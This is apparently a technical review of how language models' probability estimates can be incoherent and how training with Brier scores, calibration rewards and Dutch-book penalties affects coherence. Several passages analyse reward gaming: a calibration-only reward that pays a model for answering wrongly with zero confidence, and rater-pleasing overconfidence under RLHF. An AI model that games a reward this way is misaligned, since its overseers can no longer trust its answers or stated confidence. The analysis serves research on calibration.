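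This can happen even when each number is calibrated separately. A decision that uses several numbers needs them to be calibrated as a list, which means that among all cases with the same list of probabilities, each event's frequency must match its probability. In the weather example, four days had a probability of 0.6 for both "rain" and "dry". It rained on two of them, so the list should have been 0.5 and 0.5.

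Frequencies in any group of cases are coherent. Every day is either wet or dry, for example, so the frequencies of wet and dry days sum to one. Confidence values that match these frequencies must therefore be coherent too. The conclusion by Matta and colleagues thus holds in a narrower form: confidence must be coherent to be fully reliable for decisions that combine it.

Even then, the model's original answers don't have to be coherent, because software can adjust them before use. In the repair example, dividing each probability by their sum of 1.3 would bring the expected cost back to $1,000. The software must be given all the related probabilities and the relationships between them, and the adjustment doesn't make the probabilities accurate.

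Incoherent probabilities can still be informative when combined. Pal and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had diabetes, first given some of the patient's measurements and then given all of them. They also asked how likely the extra measurements were if the patient did or did not have diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second probability should have been.

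The models' direct answers often differed greatly from the calculated probabilities, so their probabilities were incoherent. But in six of the seven models, the probability calculated from these incoherent answers predicted the diagnosis better than the direct answer did. The direct answer was also worse than the model's first estimate, which used less information.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker may actually hold beliefs that don't form a valid probability distribution, so an agent can also be honest about incoherent beliefs. Its reported confidence could then help us predict what it will do, even if we shouldn't use that confidence in calculations. Coherence doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Andrews emphasises that a model can be perfectly coherent and have terrible beliefs and goals.

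### Do coherence norms apply to language models?

So far the case for coherence has been practical, but philosophers also ask whether an incoherent model is irrational in the way a person with contradictory beliefs is. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being arational, which means that standards of rationality don't apply at all, as with a toaster.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text generally has no beliefs and no obligation to be coherent. On their account, a belief, unlike something merely imagined, is defective if it is false. The model's internal states work well if they help to predict the next token, whether or not they represent the world correctly. Its training text is full of contradictions, so a model that learned it faithfully might assign a probability above 50% to both a statement and its negation.

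They argue that training for truthfulness can change this by giving a model's internal states the function of being true. Coherence norms then apply. The philosopher James Joyce showed that for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set with a lower Brier score whatever happens, as in the weather example. A forecaster who aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent even if nobody is betting.

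On this view, the original model wasn't required to be coherent, and RLHF may be what makes coherence a reasonable demand. But Hofweber and colleagues too readily count RLHF as training for truthfulness. Reward models often score a confident wrong answer above a correct one stated less confidently, so a model trained on those scores may have learned to please the raters more than to be right.

They also acknowledge that incoherence in a tuned model is hard to interpret, because it could be a failure of rationality or a faithful reflection of contradictory training text. Distinguishing the two would require training models from scratch on text with a known amount of contradiction.

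Another objection is that a language model may not be a single believer. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a small model trained on documents by imaginary authors with different beliefs. Any one document could be coherent, but samples from the model contradicted each other. Contradictions between separate chats might likewise be more like a disagreement between two people, which doesn't make either of them irrational.

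Smolin and Wilder found some support for this in current models. They had two models write several chains of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each chain. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the chains. Different chats can therefore develop somewhat different beliefs, although an observer could usually still use one chat to make useful predictions about another.

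This objection weakens the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't help a company that combines answers from separate chats. If two thermometers in the same spot show different temperatures, neither is irrational, but at least one is wrong, and anyone who uses both readings has to deal with the difference.

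## Training on outcomes, on calibration and on coherence itself

Training can also try to remove incoherence from a model's confidence, but the ordinary RLHF and RLVR objectives include no term for it. Some researchers instead score a model's stated confidence against what turned out to be true. Others train the model to keep its own estimates when the prompt changes, or penalise it whenever its answers are open to a Dutch book.

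### Why scoring against outcomes favours coherence

In the ten-day weather example, giving 0.6 to both "rain" and "dry" resulted in a total Brier penalty of 0.52 each day, whatever the weather, while giving 0.5 to each would have resulted in 0.50. The forecaster could have known before the day began that the coherent pair would do better.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that this holds for every continuous proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score. For any incoherent forecast about a finite set of events, some coherent forecast has a lower total penalty in every possible case. No forecast has a lower total penalty than a coherent one in every possible case.

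In their example, one event cannot happen without the other, just as there cannot be heavy rain without rain. An incoherent forecaster gives heavy rain a probability of 0.95 and rain 0.55, while a coherent one gives heavy rain 0.60 and rain 0.90.

| What happens | Penalty for 0.95 and 0.55 | Penalty for 0.60 and 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.205 | 0.170 |
| Light rain | 1.105 | 0.370 |
| No rain | 1.205 | 1.170 |

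For the Brier score, the proof is geometric. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of the possible worlds, so they form a convex shape, and an incoherent forecast $f$ lies outside it. Let $g$ be the nearest coherent forecast. Seen from $g$, the directions to $f$ and to any world $w$ are at least 90 degrees apart, and therefore

$$\|f-w\|^2\;\ge\;\|f-g\|^2+\|g-w\|^2.$$

The left side is the penalty for $f$ if $w$ is the actual world, so moving to $g$ reduces the penalty by at least $\|f-g\|^2$. For other proper rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a related measure that satisfies a similar inequality. They assume that the total penalty is a sum over events, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) notes that the result holds under much weaker conditions.

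The scoring rule does have to be proper. If the penalty were the absolute error instead of the squared error, a forecaster who gives an event probability $p$ and its complement $q$ would receive a penalty of $1-p+q$ if the event happens and $1+p-q$ if it doesn't. These penalties add up to 2, so no forecast can have a lower penalty than another in both cases, and forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 receive the same penalty as 0.5 and 0.5.

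Even with a proper scoring rule, the pressure towards coherence is weak. If the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to $1+\delta$, making them coherent reduces the total penalty by only $\delta^2/2$. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that anyone else would. Making these forecasts coherent can therefore reduce the penalty by 0.00125. The penalty will be 0.5525 if a Democrat wins and 0.4525 otherwise, a difference 80 times as large as that reduction. A model would need to learn from many outcomes to remove a contradiction that small.

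Training also has to score the answers to related questions. If it scores only forecasts of rain, the model can give any answer about dry weather, except to the extent that learning to forecast rain also changes those answers.

A human-preference reward has no such tendency. If the reward model scores confident answers higher, the language model gets a higher reward for giving 0.9 to both "rain" and "dry" than for giving 0.5 to each, whatever the weather turns out to be.

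Base models can be incoherent even though next-token prediction uses a proper scoring rule. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a simple explanation for this apparent counterexample. Suppose a training corpus has two authors who write equally often. One always asserts a certain claim and the other always denies it. The first writes 70% of the formal texts, and the second writes 70% of the informal ones.

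Suppose formal texts affirm a claim 70% of the time and informal texts affirm it 30% of the time. A perfect next-token predictor will affirm the claim with the same probabilities in those contexts. If these probabilities set the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, someone can buy a ticket for 30 cents, sell one for 70 cents, and make 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model would not help, because the predictor already matches the texts. Scoring both answers against the truth of the claim would give them the same target.

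### Adding a Brier penalty to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, brought outcome scoring into the training of reasoning models. Their method, RLCR, has the model write an answer and a confidence $q$, and gives it the reward

$$R=z-(q-z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer costs 0.81 if the model stated a confidence of 0.9, but only 0.01 if it stated 0.1.

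It isn't obvious that this reward is safe, since a model might prefer an answer it knows to be wrong, for which it can state an accurate confidence of zero. To check, let $p$ be the probability that the answer is correct. The expected reward is

$$p-\bigl[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The model does best by reporting $q=p$, which earns $p^2$ on average. Because $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

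Without the separate reward for correctness, an honest model would earn $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is just as high for an answer that is certainly wrong as for one that is certainly right. A model could therefore get the highest reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that methods which reward calibration alone can be exploited this way. One such method, *Rewarding Doubt*, uses a version of the logarithmic score, but it substantially improved calibration, even on tasks outside its training.

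Adding a correctness reward does not fully fix the logarithmic score. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer reported with zero confidence would still score higher, because it earns 0.

The formula $p^2$ also implies that RLCR rewards improvement on hard questions relatively little, which may be a weakness. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 to the expected reward, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. A plain correctness reward would add 0.10 in both cases. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that, compared with training for accuracy alone, poorly designed confidence rewards lowered accuracy mainly on harder questions.

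Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
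|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Discrimination improved less. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, while a model with the same accuracy that always stated a confidence of 0.621 would have scored 0.235. On the other datasets, RLCR was still clearly overconfident, though much less so than RLVR. In a separate experiment on mathematics problems, ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with RLVR, and accuracy was nearly the same.

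Lee and Lee (2026) found a larger loss of accuracy in *RL-ARC*, where they trained three models on mathematics with both RLVR and RLCR. RLCR reduced calibration error in all three, but it was less accurate than RLVR, by 0.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Lee and Lee's own method recovered more than half of the Llama model's lost accuracy and reduced its ECE from 0.29 to 0.25. The model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The reward has an extra penalty for a gap between the two when the answer is correct, and another for high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. With these penalties, the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't guarantee that a model does best by stating its true confidence. If both penalties have a weight of 1, for example, a model with an even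 chance of being right does best by stating a confidence of 0.4 instead of 0.5. This may still help overconfident models in practice.

RLCR also made confidence more coherent in at least one respect. Damani and colleagues added up the stated confidence in rival answers to each question, as in the normalisation check by Matta and colleagues. On HotpotQA, the sums for RLCR clustered closely around 1. On less familiar datasets they exceeded 1 but were much closer to it than the sums for RLVR.

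The reward has no term that compares rival answers, so this is good evidence that scoring against outcomes can improve coherence as a by-product. Uniformly lower confidence can't fully explain the improvement. A model that always stated 0.6 would have sums of 0.6, 1.2 or 1.8, depending on whether it gave one, two or three different answers. To keep the sums close to 1, a model has to be less confident when several answers are plausible. However, the experiment tested only rival answers to the same question, not the product rule or entailment.

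### Training on forecasts of real events

Forecasting is a better test of whether outcome scoring helps with relations between different questions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) automatically generated forecasting questions from daily news and used them for reinforcement learning. According to their post *OpenForecaster*, they trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions and tested it on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025. They used an offline collection of news articles to generate the questions and look up evidence, so that the model wouldn't see the answers.

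The trained model matched much larger commercial models, and training improved its accuracy, its calibration and the consistency of its long-term forecasts. Andrews points out that training also reduced the guaranteed profits a trader could make on the benchmark by Paleka and colleagues, although it did not target consistency.

The dominance theorem helps explain how this could happen. If a model gets the same evidence for two related questions, it minimises its expected Brier penalty on each by reporting the event's probability given that evidence. Those probabilities are coherent with each other, so a model that learned each of them perfectly would be coherent without comparing its answers. A partly trained model could still become more coherent.

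But more practice at forecasting could also make a model's answers more consistent, for example by helping it use evidence the same way each time. To separate these effects, researchers could train a second copy on the same questions with a reward for correct answers only. If that copy's forecasts were less coherent than the first's, the confidence score would probably explain the difference.

Consistency checks are particularly useful for forecasts of distant events. Paleka and colleagues generated 900 questions that resolve in 2028, along with 3,000 sets of logically related questions based on them. Researchers can't yet score forecasts on these questions against outcomes, but they can already check the forecasts for contradictions.

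### Training a model to keep its own estimates

Yamin and colleagues trained for a different kind of consistency. Their small models often changed their estimate of an event's probability after being told the penalty for a mistake. The researchers therefore asked each model for its estimate five times without mentioning penalties, then fine-tuned it to give the average of those estimates when penalties were mentioned and to choose the action that this probability implied.

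Suppose a model first gives a student a 5% chance of dropping out, and offering support is worthwhile only if that chance is above 9.1%. The training example has the model repeat 5% and withhold support, whether or not the student dropped out.

With direct answers, this reduced the excess shift from 0.16–0.24 to 0.02–0.12. The models kept most of this improvement when the same choice came in an unfamiliar form, such as a bet instead of insurance. In new subject areas, the shifts were two to three times as large as in familiar ones.

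Training with chain-of-thought answers made the shifts smaller in the four smaller models, but for Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.5 9B, prompting alone worked about as well. Reasoning helped more with choosing the action. After chain-of-thought training, Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.5 4B and Qwen3.5 9B chose actions that contradicted their own probabilities in fewer than 2% of decisions with a familiar form. On forms unlike any in their training, some models did worse than with chain-of-thought prompting alone.

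Because the targets come from the model itself, this method can be used where nobody knows the outcomes, but it also preserves the model's mistakes. If the model gives each student in a group a 5% chance of dropping out and 20% of them do, training makes it repeat the wrong number more reliably. The method also does nothing to ensure that the model's estimates for related events are consistent with each other.

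### Penalising Dutch books

The most direct approach is to penalise incoherence itself. Andrews proposes using the largest guaranteed profit from a Dutch book as the penalty, which requires no outcomes or human ratings. Andrews also recounts a precedent from 2023, in which Betz and Richardson used self-training to make language models trained on synthetic text more coherent.

Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation (RLE) uses such a penalty. Matta and colleagues report that a model they trained against Dutch books on four templates for related questions became more structurally coherent than a model fine-tuned on the Brier score, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Methods such as *ConfTuner*, which trains models with a form of the Brier score, improve calibration without targeting coherence.

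RLE is public only as an abstract, without figures or descriptions of the templates. In the longer paper on the same measurements, Matta and colleagues still call fine-tuning against conjunction or entailment violations "unexplored". It is not very surprising that a method that directly penalises incoherence reduces it more than one that doesn't. The abstract does not report how the method affects accuracy and calibration, which is more important.

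There is good reason to ask. Suppose that, on the available evidence, an event has a probability of 0.8. A Dutch-book penalty treats every coherent pair of answers about the event and its complement as equally good:

| Event | Complement | Guaranteed profit per dollar staked | Expected total Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.40 |
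| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

A model that always answers 0.5 to such questions or is always certain incurs no penalty, yet either one forecasts worse than the incoherent model in the second row. Some measures are even easier to satisfy. Mohammad and Hasan (2026) point out in *Coherence Under Commitment* that if a test counts only how far the summed probabilities of a statement and its negation exceed 1, a model can pass by committing to neither. They propose measuring commitment along with coherence.

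Dragonevskiy's experiments show that this is a real problem in training. The first used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and two kinds of Dutch book. One compared the model's probability for a statement with its probability for the negation. The other compared its answers to the same question asked as yes/no in Russian and as true/false in English. A control model trained only on true and false facts, while a second model's training added a penalty equal to the Dutch book's guaranteed profit.

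The penalty reduced the median profit from negations to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the control. But in two of the four training runs, it did this by making the answers unrelated to the facts. Some answers moved to 0.5, and others became extreme and consistent. In those two runs, accuracy on simple chains of comparisons fell to chance, while the control averaged 95%.

The obvious remedy is to reward accuracy and coherence together. In the second experiment, Dragonevskiy added a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known:

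$$\text{loss}=\text{task loss}+0.3\times\text{guaranteed profit}+0.5\times(p-t)^2,$$

where $p$ is the model's probability and $t$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The two penalties need not conflict, because moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest coherent one also lowers its total Brier penalty. A later experiment left out the Dutch-book term, which makes it possible to separate the two effects:

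| Training | Negation: median profit | Two formats: mean profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, Brier and Dutch-book penalties | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Outcome scoring alone more than halved the profit from negations compared with training on facts only, as we would expect from the theory. It did not make answers more consistent between formats, possibly because the Brier penalty left out statements about fictional people and objects, which have no true answer to score. A Dutch-book penalty can cover those statements too, because it depends only on how two questions are related.

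With both penalties, accuracy on new facts was 85%, against 83% for the control, and Dragonevskiy counted eight of the ten runs as stable. The Brier penalty probably prevented some of the collapses, but in the second experiment Dragonevskiy also saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and kept the one with the best combination of accuracy and coherence. This alone could have discarded some collapsed models. A run with the original, stronger Dutch-book penalty was also stable once these changes were in place, so the lower weight on the penalty doesn't explain the stability.

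The same approach reduced incoherence in Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different family, and slightly raised its accuracy. It was less stable in Qwen2.5-7B, where accuracy on facts fell to 51% in one of the first four runs. Dragonevskiy then tried a weaker Dutch-book penalty in two runs and a stronger Brier penalty in two others. None of these four runs collapsed, but two runs per setting are too few to show how reliable either change is.

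Low incoherence can be misleading even before this kind of training. On most patterns within a single format, betting against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers yielded almost no guaranteed profit, but the model also gave almost every answer with near certainty. Part of its apparent coherence therefore came from the same saturation that made verbal confidence look coherent in the study by Matta and colleagues. Any experiment that trains for coherence should report how extreme the answers are, along with accuracy and a Brier score.

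Another option is to correct the model's answers afterwards, without further training. Dragonevskiy moved the untrained model's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones. This raised accuracy on pairs of negated statements from 53% to 61%, but lowered it on pairs of paraphrases from 50% to 47%. The drop is consistent with the dominance theorem, which guarantees a lower total Brier penalty but not more answers on the right side of 50%.

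### Patterns outside the training

A penalty on pairs of answers can miss contradictions that involve three answers. For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.4 to each of light rain, heavy rain and no rain, and 0.6 to each of their negations. Each statement and its negation sum to 1, but the three probabilities of 0.4 sum to 1.2, even though exactly one of the three outcomes must happen.

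Dragonevskiy therefore predicted that training on pairs would carry over to new pairs of the same kind, but not to patterns with three statements. The first part held up fairly well. After training on one phrasing of negation, Phi-3.5-mini was also much more coherent than the control on a phrasing it had not trained on, with a median profit of 0.005 against the control's 0.126. The profit was practically zero on the phrasing it had trained on, so the model had learned something about the particular words as well as about negation.

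The results for patterns with three statements were mixed:

| Pattern, not in the training | Before training | Facts only | With Dutch-book penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B" compared with A and B | 0.070 | 0.118 | 0.069 |
| Chains such as "taller than" | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |

The figures are average profits, with the top row from the first experiment and the bottom row from the second. Dragonevskiy reads the result for "A and B" as no improvement, which is right compared with the untrained model. But training on facts alone made that model less coherent, and the penalty seems to have prevented this. Chains of comparisons improved, contrary to the prediction, but they were already close to coherent and had little room to improve.

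This is weak evidence for a general sense of coherence. Paleka and colleagues found a similar limit without training. When they forced GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy one check, the forecasts did not reliably improve on the others. RLE did better than Brier fine-tuning on unfamiliar data, but the unfamiliar data could be new topics in the same four templates, which is a much easier test than a new rule of probability.

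Training on every possible pattern isn't feasible. Checking whether probabilities for an arbitrary set of logically related statements are coherent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Dragonevskiy proposes training a second, small network to look for profitable bets. In a test, this network had to divide its budget between real Dutch books and decoys without being told which were which. The share it spent on real ones rose from about half to 75%, and the language model trained against it became about as coherent as one trained against the exact penalty. All the bets came from fixed templates, and it is not yet known whether such a network could find contradictions in ordinary text.
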